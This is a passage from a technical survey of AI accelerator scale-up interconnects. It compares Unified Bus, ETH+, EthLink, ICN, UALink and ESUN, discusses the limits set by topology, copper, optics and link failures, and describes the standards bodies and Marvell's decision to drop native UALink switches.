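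The results also depend on Li's model, because Li has not run the design on a physical FPGA. The simulated RoCE latencies do agree with published measurements of NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 adapter to within 5%. Another comparison, in which NVLink and CXL lose nearly all their throughput on imperfect links, is much weaker because it assumes that every lost packet forces a one-millisecond reset. Both normally repair damaged data with link-level retry in far less time.

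The project is an encouraging but incomplete test of the specification. The public text was detailed enough for Li to implement the main operations, all the ordering modes and recovery from the loss of small packets, and the software passed 17 functional tests. It omits some fault handling and cannot yet resend a large write after a loss, but these are unfinished parts of the project, not known gaps in the standard.

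The UB standard describes how switches warn senders of congestion, but it lets each vendor choose the queue length that triggers a warning and the encoding of the accompanying bandwidth hint. Two companies could therefore follow the standard and still build parts that respond differently to the same congestion. Li did not connect OpenURMA to an Ascend chip, so the project does not show that a UB device built outside Huawei would work with Huawei's.

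### ETH+, EthLink and ICN

ETH+ identifies accelerators differently from other Ethernet-based designs. It forwards packets by a 32-bit identifier in a header modelled on IPv6, whereas ESUN uses the Ethernet address. Switches can use the same identifier across several layers, which suits the consortium's UPN 512, a two-layer design for 512 accelerators.

Alibaba Cloud and the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences lead the ETH+ consortium, although Alibaba also has a seat in UALink. The consortium formed in July 2023 and released version 1.0 in September 2024, before UALink or Broadcom had published a specification. It has since announced a cabinet for 64 GPUs, a 400 Gb/s network adapter and a 25.6 Tb/s switch chip. In 2026, Alibaba Cloud published an extension that lets switches or adapters carry out collectives, including All-to-All. For All-to-All, the extension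 can take work off the accelerators but can't reduce the traffic.

The public description of ByteDance's EthLink has a 6-byte header and a 4-byte error check, so 256 bytes of data take at least 266 bytes to send, the lowest figure in Xu and colleagues' comparison. However, this count leaves out the bytes that describe the memory operation. If there were 12 of them, as in SUE-T, the share of useful data would fall from 96.2% to 92.1%, about the same as the upper limit for Broadcom's SUE.

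ICN follows NVIDIA's approach, with one company supplying the accelerator, the links, the switch and the collectives library. T-Head launched its Zhenwu M890P accelerator and ICN Switch 1.0 in May 2026. The accelerator has 144 GB of memory and 800 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth, and the switch connects 64 accelerators at full speed. The switch's 25.6 Tb/s would be enough for 64 ports of 400 Gb/s, one for each accelerator. T-Head has also announced a 128-accelerator system. The same switch could connect all 128 in a single layer with 200 Gb/s ports, but each accelerator would then need links to twice as many switches to keep its bandwidth.

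### Who can build them

| Design | Public documents | Hardware | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Bus | Base specification 2.1 | In use in Huawei's supernodes | Specification is free to download but subject to licence terms |
| ETH+ | Consortium specification 1.1 | Prototypes and some reported deployments | Specification and some hardware designs are public |
| EthLink | Architecture white paper | ByteDance reports testing it in deployment | ByteDance controls the implementation |
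| ICN | Few protocol details | On sale since May 2026 | Public documents are too limited to build a compatible part |

UB and ETH+ are the realistic candidates for an outside chip designer, but Xu and colleagues caution that a public specification does not imply an unrestricted licence or interoperable products from several vendors. A company would have to settle the licence terms before designing a chip, then test the chip against existing hardware.

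Engineers at Huawei and Alibaba co-wrote the survey, and they have an interest in how these designs appear. The survey still labels UB's production use "vendor-reported", and the same caution applies to EthLink, because the evidence for it comes from ByteDance.

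## What limits the size of a scale-up domain

The domains described so far range from eight accelerators in an AMD server to 9,600 in Google's TPU 8t system. Their size depends on the topology (the pattern of links), switch capacity, cable reach and how often parts fail.

### Meshes, switches and tori

The table compares topologies for 64 accelerators, using Xu and colleagues' distinctions. The All-to-All column shows the maximum share of each accelerator's bandwidth that it can use when every accelerator sends the same amount of data to every other.

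| Topology | Links per accelerator | Longest path | All-to-All limit | What runs out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mesh | 63 | 1 link | 100% | Link circuits on each chip, then cables |
| One level of switches | 1 per plane | 1 switch | 100% | Ports on each switch |
| Two levels of switches | 1 per plane | 3 switches | 100% with enough links between levels | Bandwidth between levels |
| Torus, 4 × 4 × 4 | 6 | 6 links | 33% | Bandwidth across the middle |
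| Three-dimensional full mesh, 4 × 4 × 4 | 9 | 3 links | 44% | Bandwidth across the middle |

The drawbacks of a full mesh like AMD's eight-GPU design grow quickly with size. A full mesh of 64 accelerators needs 2,016 links, and two accelerators exchanging data over their direct link could use only 1.6% of their bandwidth.

A torus needs six links per chip at any size, but traffic between distant chips has to share them. A cut that divides the 64-chip torus into two halves crosses 32 links. Each link carries a sixth of one chip's bandwidth, so together they carry as much as 5.3 chips can send. In an All-to-All, each of the 32 chips on one side sends about half its data to the other side, which at full speed would be as much as 16 chips can send. The links can carry only a third of that, so the All-to-All is limited to about a third of full speed. For a torus of 16 × 24 × 24 chips, the same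 calculation gives a limit of one eighteenth of full speed.

Google shifted the wraparound links in the TPU v4's "twisted" torus, but *RailX* (2025) notes that this at most doubles the bisection bandwidth.

In a three-dimensional full mesh, which Huawei uses in a design called UB-Mesh, each chip has a direct link to every other chip in its row along each dimension. Paths are shorter than in a torus, but each link is slower because the chip divides its bandwidth among more links. *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026) finds that the torus and the full mesh both have lower effective All-to-All bandwidth than switched networks. Their advantage is that the operator doesn't have to buy switches.

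### The limit with one level of switches

With a single level of switches, the largest possible domain follows from three numbers:

- C is the capacity of one switch.
- B is the total bandwidth of one accelerator.
- b is the bandwidth that each accelerator has to each switch.

A switch with total bandwidth C can serve C / b accelerators, where b is the bandwidth between each accelerator and the switch. An accelerator with total bandwidth B needs B / b planes, each with one switch. For a Blackwell rack, this gives 28.8 Tb/s ÷ 400 Gb/s = 72 GPUs and 7.2 Tb/s ÷ 400 Gb/s = 18 planes.

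The next table keeps the accelerator's bandwidth at 7.2 Tb/s and varies the other two numbers.

| Bandwidth to each switch | Planes | Accelerators with 51.2 Tb/s switches | With 102.4 Tb/s | With 204.8 Tb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 Gb/s | 9 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| 400 Gb/s | 18 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
| 200 Gb/s | 36 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |

As with UALink, narrower connections allow a larger domain with the same switch chip, but each packet takes longer to send. A 4,096-byte packet takes 41 nanoseconds at 800 Gb/s and 164 nanoseconds at 200 Gb/s.

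Connecting 1,024 accelerators in one level of switches requires 204.8 Tb/s per switch, even with only a single 200 Gb/s lane from each accelerator to each switch. That is twice the capacity of Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, and no switch announced so far can do it. The maximum of 1,024 in the UALink, SUE and EthLink specifications is therefore a limit on how many accelerators can be addressed.

Vaidya's slides show Broadcom's largest switch chip growing from 0.64 Tb/s in 2010 to 102.4 Tb/s now, doubling about every two years. At that pace, a 204.8 Tb/s chip would arrive around 2028. But if lanes have reached 400 Gb/s by then and accelerators use them, the chip will have only 512 ports.

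Wiring also becomes a problem as a domain grows. A Blackwell GPU has 36 lanes in each direction, and each lane needs its own pair of wires, so a 72-GPU rack contains 5,184 pairs. A domain of 1,024 such GPUs would need 73,728.

### Why copper keeps a domain in one rack

Copper cables lose more of a signal at higher frequencies because the current flows in a thinner layer at the surface of the wire, which raises the resistance, and because the insulation absorbs more energy. A 200 Gb/s lane with four voltage levels alternates at up to 53 GHz, twice the frequency of a 100 Gb/s lane. Doubling the frequency multiplies the loss per metre by roughly 1.4 to 2, so a cable can be only 50% to 70% as long for the same total loss. The cable has to be even shorter than that because the circuit boards and connectors at each end also lose more.

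Microsoft's *Breaking the networking wall in AI infrastructure* puts the reach of copper links at less than 2 metres. Running cables over the circuit board instead of sending the signal through it avoids some of the loss, as *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) describes. Active cables with retimers reach further but use more power.

A 2-metre cable can connect accelerators and switches within one rack, but seldom across several. Designers who want a larger copper domain therefore have to pack more accelerators into the same space. Microsoft says such racks consume hundreds of kilowatts, which makes cooling and mechanical design difficult.

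Cooling equipment can push accelerators apart. Drew Alduino, Meta's director of optical infrastructure, said in October 2025 that some of the company's systems used two racks for computing and six in total with cooling included. Keeping a copper backplane between the two computing racks was already a challenge, according to Converge Digest's *PECC Summit* (2025).

In March 2026, Alduino said that domains of more than 144 accelerators strain the practical limits of copper and those of more than 256 will probably need optics (reported in Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum*, 2026). Huawei's CloudMatrix384 already uses optics.

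### Power and cost of optical links

Most optical links use pluggable modules, which fit into sockets at the front of a switch. The electrical signal crosses the circuit board to the module, where a digital signal processor cleans it up and a laser sends it down a fibre.

ServeTheHome's *Broadcom CPO Reliability Testing with TH5-Bailly* puts a module's power at 12 watts or more. If each module carries 800 Gb/s, a Blackwell GPU would need nine of them, or 108 watts, for its NVLink traffic. The switches would need nine more per GPU, bringing the total for 72 GPUs to 15.6 kW.

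Linear pluggable modules leave out the signal processor and use 30% to 50% less power, according to APNIC's *Co-Packaged Optics* (2025). They depend on the switch chip to send a clean enough signal across the board, which gets harder as lanes become faster.

Co-packaged optics (CPO) shorten the electrical path by putting the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip or accelerator. In Meta's tests, CPO cut power by about 65%, which would reduce the 108 watts to 38. A 12-watt module uses 7.5 picojoules per bit, counting both directions, and a 65% saving would bring that to 2.6. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* estimates that optics match passive copper at 5 picojoules per bit. The comparison is rough because the module figures leave out the link circuits in the chips.

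Cost is another obstacle. *Reconfigurable Free-Space Optical Interconnects* (Lee, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reports that fibres and related parts make up more than 30% of the cost of a co-packaged switch. It cites a target for short optical links of less than $0.10 per Gb/s. At $0.10, links for one Blackwell GPU's bandwidth would cost $720.

Pluggable modules also take up a lot of space. Optics & Photonics News' *Scaling AI Data Centers with XPO Optics* (2026) calculates that a 204.8 Tb/s switch would need four rack units to fit 1.6 Tb/s modules on its front panel. The 36 switches in a domain of 1,024 accelerators would take up 144 units, or about three racks. The article promotes XPO, a denser, liquid-cooled pluggable module. One of its writers, Arista co-founder Andreas Bechtolsheim, has long argued against co-packaged optics (CPO). In 2025 he said that linear modules and CPO used about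 the same power in the 1.6 Tb/s generation, so the extra complexity of CPO was hard to justify.

### How often optical links fail

Microsoft and Xu et al. both report that optical cables can fail up to 100 times as often as copper ones. Lasers are sensitive to heat, and dust can block the connectors.

CPO has fewer separate parts, and early results are encouraging. By October 2025, Meta had run co-packaged devices for about 15 million device-hours (devices multiplied by the hours each ran) and pluggable modules for 2 million. The co-packaged devices ran about five times as long between failures. ServeTheHome gives their average as 2.5 million hours, which implies about 0.5 million for the pluggables. That would mean only about four pluggable failures in 2 million hours, so the factor of five is imprecise. Meta has since passed 50 million device-hours with a second generation of CPO. Converge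 Digest reports that it still looks more reliable than pluggables, but Alduino said longer tests were needed.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a report that, in Alibaba's cluster network, 0.057% of the links between network adapters and their first switch fail each month, or one failure per 1.28 million link-hours.

The table applies these rates to domains in which each accelerator has nine 800 Gb/s links. It assumes each rate is for one link, though the sources do not make this clear.

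| Type of link | Hours between failures of one link | 72 accelerators: a failure every | 1,024 accelerators: a failure every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluggable optics in Meta's test | 0.5 million | 32 days | 2.3 days |
| Alibaba's adapter links | 1.28 million | 82 days | 5.8 days |
| CPO in Meta's test | 2.5 million | 161 days | 11 days |
| Copper, if 100 times as reliable as the pluggables | 50 million | 8.8 years | 226 days |

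Even with CPO, a large optical domain would have to survive link failures routinely. Short interruptions, called link flaps, also matter because they can stall a job even when nothing has broken. Broadcom announced that its co-packaged switches ran at Meta for a million port-hours without a flap. That is a good result, but the sample is small enough to be statistically compatible with one flap per 330,000 hours on each link, or one every day and a half in a domain with 9,216 links.

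The main argument against co-packaged optics (CPO) is that they are harder to repair. A technician can replace a pluggable module in seconds, but a fault in co-packaged optics may disable several ports and require removing the whole switch. Meta is therefore looking at designs that technicians can repair in place.

### Co-packaged optics and microLEDs in late 2026

Co-packaged optics (CPO) has reached production first in cluster networks. In November 2026, the cloud company Lambda announced that it had connected more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA's co-packaged switches (Rojas, 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*). Those switches connect NVL72 racks to one another, while the scale-up links inside each rack are still copper.

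For scale-up, co-packaged optics (CPO) is mostly at the planning stage. *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave* (Chen, 2026) describes NVIDIA's plans for co-packaged scale-up switches, with bandwidth per rack rising from 130 TB/s for Blackwell to more than 1,000 TB/s for Feynman. Engineers from AMD, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI are working on a shared optical standard called OCI, according to The CODEW's *Networking Watch* (2026). Manufacturing could still delay these plans. *CPO nears mass production* (Tu, 2026) lists precise alignment, yield and maintenance among the open problems.

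Microsoft is developing a different kind of optical cable, MOSAIC, which replaces a few fast lasers with hundreds of slow microLEDs, tiny lights originally made for displays. Each microLED carries 2 Gb/s, so a 20 × 20 array carries 800 Gb/s, and it fits on less than a square millimetre of silicon. The light travels through imaging fibre, which was made for medical endoscopes and has thousands of cores in one strand.

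The slow channels do not need a signal processor, and the manufacturer can add spares cheaply. Twenty extra microLEDs would enlarge the array by 5% and let any 20 fail without reducing the cable's speed. Microsoft, which is developing MOSAIC, estimates that at best it could use 68% less power than ordinary optical cables, fail 100 times less often and reach 50 metres. That would make it about as reliable as copper, with 25 times the reach. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft expects to bring the cables to market by late 2027.

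### The price of a second switch level

Once optics remove the limit on distance, a designer can add a second level of switches. With 64-port switches, each lower switch can use 32 ports for accelerators and 32 for links to the upper level. One plane can then connect 2,048 accelerators instead of 64, but it needs 96 switches, three times as many per accelerator as a single-level network.

Adding a second level of switches more than doubles the delay. By APNIC's figures, data takes 496 nanoseconds to cross one purpose-built Ethernet switch and two short copper cables. A two-level path adds two switches, at 100 nanoseconds each, and two links, whose circuits take 150 nanoseconds each. If the extra links are 20-metre fibres, light takes another 100 nanoseconds to travel through each, bringing the total to 1,196 nanoseconds. An eight-way ring AllReduce, which has 14 rounds, would then take 16.7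 microseconds instead of 6.9, longer than the 4 to 10 microseconds that Xu and colleagues allow during decoding. Software can avoid the extra delay by keeping each tensor group under one switch.

A second level of switches makes congestion harder to control. In a single-level network, data queues mainly when several accelerators send to the same destination. With two levels, streams to different destinations can also compete for the same upward link. Suppose each of the 32 accelerators below a switch sends one stream to another part of the domain, and the switch assigns each stream to an upward link at random. On average, 36% of the links would carry nothing while others carried two or more streams.

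Switches can prevent such collisions by spreading individual packets over all the links, but this causes the same ordering problems as parallel planes. Accelerators also need to send more slowly when a queue builds up further along the path, because credits alone would let the delay spread from switch to switch. SUE-T leaves congestion control for several levels to future work, according to Xu and colleagues.

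Faults are also simpler to handle with one level of switches. If a link fails, the accelerator stops using that plane and sends its data over the others. With two levels, a broken link between switches affects every accelerator that might use it, and the network has to route traffic around it. Meshes and tori also have to route around broken links. Huawei's UB-Mesh, for example, sends the data through other accelerators.

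### One failure in a large domain

Vaidya describes faults in scale-up networks as "very disruptive", though how disruptive they are depends on what fails. An accelerator with nine planes loses 11% of its bandwidth when one link fails. A ring can go no faster than its slowest member, so a large AllReduce then takes 12.5% longer for the whole group. With 36 planes, it takes only 2.9% longer, which is another advantage of many narrow connections.

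When an accelerator fails, the job usually stops until software replaces the accelerator or rearranges the work. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). *Morphlux* (2025) attributes 30% of these interruptions to faulty GPUs, which works out to one GPU failure per 169,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a domain of 72 GPUs would lose one every 98 days, a domain of 1,024 every week, and a domain of 9,216 every 18 hours.

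Scale-up links have caused far fewer failures so far. *From Detection to Recovery* cites ByteDance data from clusters totaling more than 10,000 GPUs, where NVLink errors accounted for 1.7% of failures. That share would probably rise if optical links replaced copper.

In a torus, one failed chip can also put healthy ones out of use. Google moves the job off the rack that contains the faulty TPU, so the job loses the other 63 chips in that rack too. *Morphlux* points out that the operator may not have a completely free rack to use instead.

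### How much spare capacity to keep

Companies publish little about how many accelerators they keep in reserve. In Google's TPU 8i pods, at least 128 of the 1,152 chips, or 11%, are spares. An operator who runs a 64-GPU group in a 72-GPU rack also has 11% in reserve. For links, 20% of each chip's backplane lanes in AWS's Trainium3 are spares.

Larger domains can manage with a smaller share of spares. Suppose 0.1% of GPUs are out of service at any time and fail independently of one another:

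| Working GPUs needed | Enough without spares | Spares added | Enough with spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 94% of the time | 1 (1.6%) | 99.8% of the time |
| 1,024 | 36% of the time | 4 (0.4%) | 99.6% of the time |

This assumes that any spare can replace any failed GPU, which is easier to arrange with switches than in a torus, where a GPU's position matters. Real systems need a larger reserve because failures are not always independent. For example, replacing one GPU may mean removing a tray that holds several others.

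## Which firms shape the standards

Four industry bodies publish most of the open standards described so far: PCI-SIG, the CXL Consortium, the UALink Consortium and the Open Compute Project (OCP), whose ESUN group works on Ethernet for scale-up. Engineers from member companies write the specifications. None of the four can make a member build what the group has agreed, so a company's influence depends partly on its role in these bodies and partly on what it makes or buys.

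The company that writes the first draft of a standard has an advantage because its engineers already know the design when other companies first read it. Intel designed CXL before handing it to a consortium, UALink grew out of AMD's Infinity Fabric, and SUE-T builds on Broadcom's SUE.

### From draft to final specification

PCI-SIG has about a thousand member companies, which elect a board of nine. In 2025 the board was AMD, Arm, Dell, IBM, Intel, Keysight, NVIDIA, Qualcomm and Synopsys. Engineers from the member companies take each specification through numbered drafts. Draft 0.3 sets out the concept, and 0.5 is the first full draft. The electrical design must have worked on test chips by draft 0.7, and the engineers accept no new features after that. Members have time at draft 0.9 to check whether their patents cover anything in the text, and version 1.0 follows. PCIe 8.0 is at draft 0.5,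 so members can still propose new features.

The CXL Consortium's board is larger and includes big buyers (Alibaba, Google, Meta and Microsoft) as well as chipmakers (AMD, Arm, IBM, Intel, NVIDIA and Samsung). In 2022 the consortium took over the specifications of two competing groups, Gen-Z and OpenCAPI, which left CXL with little competition as an open coherent link. But CXL runs on PCIe's wires, so the consortium cannot make it faster until PCI-SIG speeds up PCIe. CXL 4.0, for example, came out five months after PCIe 7.0.

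The UALink Consortium offers two kinds of membership below its board. An Adopter pays $5,000 in the first year and $3,000 in each later year. A Contributor pays $25,000 and then $15,000, and its engineers can join the technical working groups and read unfinished specifications. Both fees are tiny compared with the cost of designing a chip, so they probably deter very few companies. For a chip designer, the main benefit of the higher fee is earlier access to the specifications. The consortium planned to give Contributors version 1.0 in 2024, and it released the public copy in April 2025. If it kept to its plan, Contributors had the specification at least three months before the public did.

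UALink's board also decides how the consortium works with other organisations. The consortium's management specification uses Redfish, a server-monitoring standard from the industry group DMTF. DMTF's board approved a joint work plan with UALink on 18 December 2025, and UALink's board approved it on 8 January 2026 (DMTF, 2026).

UALink's board has less control over lane speed because the standard's 200 Gb/s version takes its physical layer from P802.3dj, an IEEE Ethernet project. Individual engineers vote on that project instead of companies, and many work for firms that would rather sell Ethernet than UALink.

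OCP is more open than the other three. Facebook, now Meta, started it in 2011 to share designs for data-centre hardware. Companies contribute specifications, and OCP's technical committees review them before the foundation publishes them. Twelve companies founded ESUN in October 2025: AMD, Arista, Arm, Broadcom, Cisco, HPE, Marvell, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Oracle. AMD, Arm and NVIDIA joined the OCP foundation's board in the same month.

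ESUN's founders took five months to reach version 1.0, UALink's took eleven, and PCI-SIG took three years to develop PCIe 7.0. The comparison is a little unfair to PCI-SIG, which had to develop a faster electrical signal, while ESUN's engineers mostly chose and trimmed parts of existing Ethernet.

### Reading a specification and having the right to build it

Access to a specification does not automatically include permission to build from it. Some patents are "essential", meaning that nobody can follow the standard without using them, so a chip designer needs to know on what terms the other members will license theirs.

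The public copy of UALink 1.0 comes with a free copyright licence for evaluation only, which the UALink Consortium can revoke and the reader cannot pass on. According to the consortium's *The Membership Advantage*, a company must become at least an Adopter to build products under the consortium's intellectual-property protections. Before signing, it must accept the bylaws, the intellectual-property policy and an antitrust policy. Standards groups have antitrust policies because their members are competitors, who may agree on technical specifications but not on prices.

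The CXL Consortium similarly offers the public a free evaluation copy and gives members protections. PCI-SIG's members promise to license essential patents on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, which allow the owner to charge a royalty. OCP uses agreements drafted by the Open Web Foundation, under which contributors license their essential patents free of charge. OCP's terms are therefore the most attractive of the four for a small chip company, at least on paper. These promises bind only the companies that make them, so a patent owner outside the group can still sue.

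The standards bodies also differ in how they check finished products. PCI-SIG runs compliance workshops, the CXL Consortium runs test events, and each keeps a list of approved products. A similar list for UALink or ESUN would be of little use to buyers at present because so few switches exist. OCP lets suppliers use the labels "OCP Inspired" and "OCP Accepted", which reflect how closely a product follows an OCP design and how much of that design the supplier publishes. A buyer would still have to test whether one company's switch works with another company's accelerator.

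### What each kind of company wants

NVIDIA sells complete racks, and NVLink is one reason to buy them. NVIDIA benefits from open standards for the parts around its GPUs, such as memory and storage, because other companies compete to supply those parts. An open standard for the links between GPUs would expose NVIDIA to competition.

AMD, Intel and Qualcomm sell far fewer AI accelerators than NVIDIA, so each would find it harder to pay for a new generation of switches on its own, and a shared standard spreads the cost. AMD is the most committed of the three. Kurtis Bowman, UALink's chair, is AMD's director of architecture and strategy, and he signed AMD's endorsement in the UALink Consortium's *Statement of Support for the UALink™ 2.0 Specification* (2026).

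Intel's interests are divided between UALink and NVLink. It sits on UALink's board, but it will also build processors that connect to NVIDIA's GPUs over NVLink, and NVIDIA agreed in September 2025 to invest $5 billion in the company. Qualcomm joined NVLink Fusion in May 2025 and that December completed its purchase of Alphawave, which licenses link circuits, so it can profit from several standards without choosing one.

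Switch makers have the clearest reason to favour Ethernet. A company that already sells Ethernet chips for scale-out can reuse much of the design, software and sales force for scale-up. Broadcom has more to gain than most because it is the largest independent seller of Ethernet switch chips and also helps cloud companies design accelerators, so it can offer both ends of a SUE link. Arista builds its switches largely around Broadcom's chips, so its interests are close to Broadcom's, while Cisco designs many of its own chips.

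Connectivity specialists such as Astera Labs and Credo make the retimers, cables and switches that connect other companies' chips. They have little to sell into a closed rack unless the company that controls its design lets them supply parts. Astera Labs has a seat on UALink's board and is also an NVLink Fusion partner. Most of its sales so far depend on PCIe.

Companies that license design blocks can earn money from every protocol a chip designer might need. Synopsys sits on the boards of both PCI-SIG and UALink, and also sells link circuits for ESUN and SUE. Competition among the standards is not necessarily bad for Synopsys, because an undecided customer may license designs for more than one. NVIDIA bought $2 billion of Synopsys shares in December 2025.

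Cloud companies want at least two suppliers for every part, and their orders influence standards more than their votes do. 张's *AI基础设施撞上“墙”！* quotes Dave Lazovsky, who runs Marvell's data-centre networking business, as saying that about four companies make up more than 75% of the market for data-centre infrastructure. He says Marvell works inside these customers' development teams and plans switches with them years ahead. With so few buyers, a switch may lose its market if one or two change their minds.

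### Seats in rival groups

The table shows which companies held the leading seats in each body. Board seats are as of 2025, and a company marked with a dash may still be an ordinary member.

| Company | PCI-SIG board | CXL board | UALink board | ESUN founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Intel | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Cisco, HPE, Meta, Microsoft | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
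| Alibaba, Google | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Synopsys | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Apple, Astera Labs, AWS | – | – | Yes | – |
| Arista, Broadcom, Marvell | – | – | – | Yes |

NVIDIA holds seats in both CXL and ESUN because it has uses for both, even though each has supporters who hoped to replace NVLink. CXL lets customers attach other companies' memory devices to NVIDIA's Vera processor while the GPUs stay on NVLink. A seat on the CXL board also lets NVIDIA influence how far CXL moves beyond memory.

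NVIDIA has a stake in ESUN because it sells Ethernet switches and network adapters. If a customer insists on Ethernet for scale-up, NVIDIA would rather sell the switch than lose the whole order. ESUN's engineers were also about to finalize a new header format, and a switch maker that stayed out might have ended up with chips that could not read it. Taking part requires some engineers' time but does not oblige NVIDIA to build ESUN into a GPU.

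ESUN reached version 1.0 in five months, so there is little sign that the company joined to slow the work down, though its position might give it a reason to.

Other companies hedge in the same way. Google has sat on UALink's board while connecting its TPUs with ICI, and Alibaba has a seat there while co-leading ETH+ and selling ICN. A membership list is therefore weak evidence of what its members will build, and orders and shipping products are much better.

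### From UALink's launch to ESUN

*UALink debuts its first AI interconnect spec* (2025) lists Broadcom among the companies that formed UALink in May 2024, together with AMD, Cisco, Google, HPE, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. Broadcom was the leading maker of Ethernet switch chips, and several of the other founders were among the largest buyers.

Blocks and Files' *UALink Consortium invites new members to shape open AI interconnect standard* lists nine companies on the consortium's board when it incorporated in October 2024: AMD, AWS, Astera Labs, Cisco, Google, HPE, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. Broadcom is not among them, so it had left the leadership within five months, well before the first specification. It published SUE in April 2025, the same month that UALink 1.0 came out. Broadcom's commercial interest is enough to explain the split, because a native UALink switch would compete with the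 Ethernet chips it already sells.

Alibaba, Apple and Synopsys joined the UALink Consortium's board in January 2025, bringing it to twelve companies, and total membership passed 65, according to the consortium's *Ultra Accelerator Link Consortium (UALink) Welcomes Alibaba, Apple and Synopsys to Board*. In *UALink versus NVLink*, Schell was confident that the consortium's work would challenge NVIDIA's proprietary links but did not say when.

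ESUN made UALink's position harder. Five of ESUN's twelve founders (AMD, Cisco, HPE, Meta and Microsoft) also had seats on UALink's board. They could support both, because UALink's reads and writes can cross an ESUN switch. But sending them that way does not require a native UALink switch, and the companies that were expected to buy those switches now had an alternative that Broadcom supported.

HPE completed its purchase of the network-equipment maker Juniper in July 2025, and HPE's Helios racks use an Ethernet switch that Juniper designed with Broadcom. HPE is therefore shipping AMD's accelerators without native UALink switches, even though it is a founding member of UALink's board.

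### Marvell buys its way into scale-up

Marvell tried to serve both camps. *The Quiet Architect*, by bepresearch, lists two purchases within about a month. In December 2025, Marvell agreed to buy Celestial AI, which develops optical links between chips, for $3.25 billion, with further payments that could raise the price to $5.5 billion. The second purchase, in January 2026, was XConn Technologies, a CXL switch maker, for about $540 million. Marvell also gained engineers from that deal to work on UALink switches.

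On its March 2026 earnings call, Marvell said its acquisitions had significantly improved its position in scale-up networking. XConn's price was modest for a company of Marvell's size, about a fourth of the $2.2 billion in revenue Marvell had just reported for one quarter.

At that stage, according to the investor site Zacks, Marvell was supporting both UALink and ESUN. It expected to send customers samples of 115 and 57 Tb/s scale-up switches in fiscal 2027, which ends in January 2027, with volume production to follow in 2028. A 115.2 Tb/s switch has 576 lanes at 200 Gb/s, so one layer of these switches could have connected 576 accelerators, the domain size Lazovsky expects to follow today's 144.

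Futurum Group's *Marvell’s XConn Buy Yields a Two-Pronged Open Fabric Play Against NVLink* considered Marvell a natural supplier for companies that wanted an alternative to NVIDIA. It compared NVLink to InfiniBand, and the open standards, including UALink, to Ethernet. In the earlier contest over cluster networks, InfiniBand performed better, but Ethernet won more of the market because it was cheaper, more flexible and easier to obtain. The analogy's weakness is that UALink was new and had none of Ethernet's existing factories, customers or software.

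### Marvell cancels its native UALink switches

Marvell is stopping development of native UALink switches and will concentrate on UALink over Ethernet, ESUN and other Ethernet-based products for scale-up. On the earnings call for the quarterly results it reported on 1 December 2026, its chief executive, Matt Murphy, summed up the new direction by saying "as they say in the networking business, Ethernet always wins", as Shilov reported three days later.

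Marvell has money to spend on networks but has chosen to spend it elsewhere, so the decision does not appear to come from financial trouble. Reuters' *Marvell forecasts quarterly revenue largely above estimates* (2026) attributes the strong forecast to demand for custom chips and optical networking equipment. The share price had risen 80% during the year and fell only 1.5% after the results. A month earlier, Marvell (2026) had announced a merger with Lumentum, which makes lasers and other optical parts.

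It also doesn't seem to reflect doubts about UALink's technology. At the Six Five Summit earlier in 2026, Lazovsky described UALink as inherently more efficient than sending Ethernet packets, and said that Marvell had already put co-packaged optics on switches for both protocols. He also said that some customers preferred Ethernet, others were following UALink, and one was deploying a network entirely of its own. If the UALink customers then moved to Ethernet, a native UALink switch would have had very few buyers left, however good it was.

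Shilov reports that UALink's adopters are dropping the technology, and their product plans fit that description to different degrees. AMD is the most important case. An AMD employee chairs the UALink consortium, yet the company's Helios rack doesn't use native UALink links or switches. AWS still plans a UALink switch for Trainium3, but it has committed to NVLink Fusion for Trainium4. Neither company has abandoned UALink completely, but customers that run UALink over Ethernet buy Ethernet switches rather than UALink ones.

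Marvell's existing business helps explain the choice. According to Zacks, Marvell expected more than $500 million in revenue from data-centre switches in fiscal 2027. Its Ethernet chips already reach 51.2 Tb/s, and a 100 Tb/s generation is planned for 2026. A native UALink switch would have needed its own development, testing and software, and reached volume production only in 2028. The XConn purchase keeps some of its value because the CXL switches are a separate product line and the engineers can work on Ethernet instead.

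Marvell's decision supports the claim that a new open switch has trouble competing with Ethernet when the same few companies would buy either. Ethernet doesn't always win, though. The most widely used switched scale-up network is NVLink, which isn't Ethernet and which NVIDIA has sold for a decade.

### Who is left to build native switches

The consortium made its main argument for native switches, that they need much less silicon than Ethernet switches, before the cancellation. Bowman had also said that some suppliers would combine UALink with Ethernet, so Marvell's new plan does not contradict the consortium's position. UALink can survive as a shared protocol for reads and writes even if few companies use its link layer.

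That would be a smaller role for UALink than its members designed. In April 2026, UALink Consortium members were promoting version 2.0 and its switch-based collectives, which Astera Labs said in its endorsement could further improve performance for hyperscalers. Ethernet switch makers could each implement such collectives differently or leave them out.

Astera Labs is the most likely of the remaining companies to supply a native UALink switch. It sits on the UALink board, already sells large PCIe switches for scale-up and has told investors that it plans UALink products. AWS, which uses those PCIe switches in Trainium3, would be an obvious first customer for a UALink successor. Upscale AI depends less on UALink because its SkyFabriX chip supports ESUN, so it can sell the chip even if no one buys native UALink.

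If Astera Labs became the only seller of native switches, its customers would depend on one company much as NVLink's customers depend on NVIDIA. The specification would still be public, and a second supplier could enter the market later without Astera Labs' permission. But that supplier would need to expect enough orders to pay for the chip, and Marvell has just concluded that it would not get enough.
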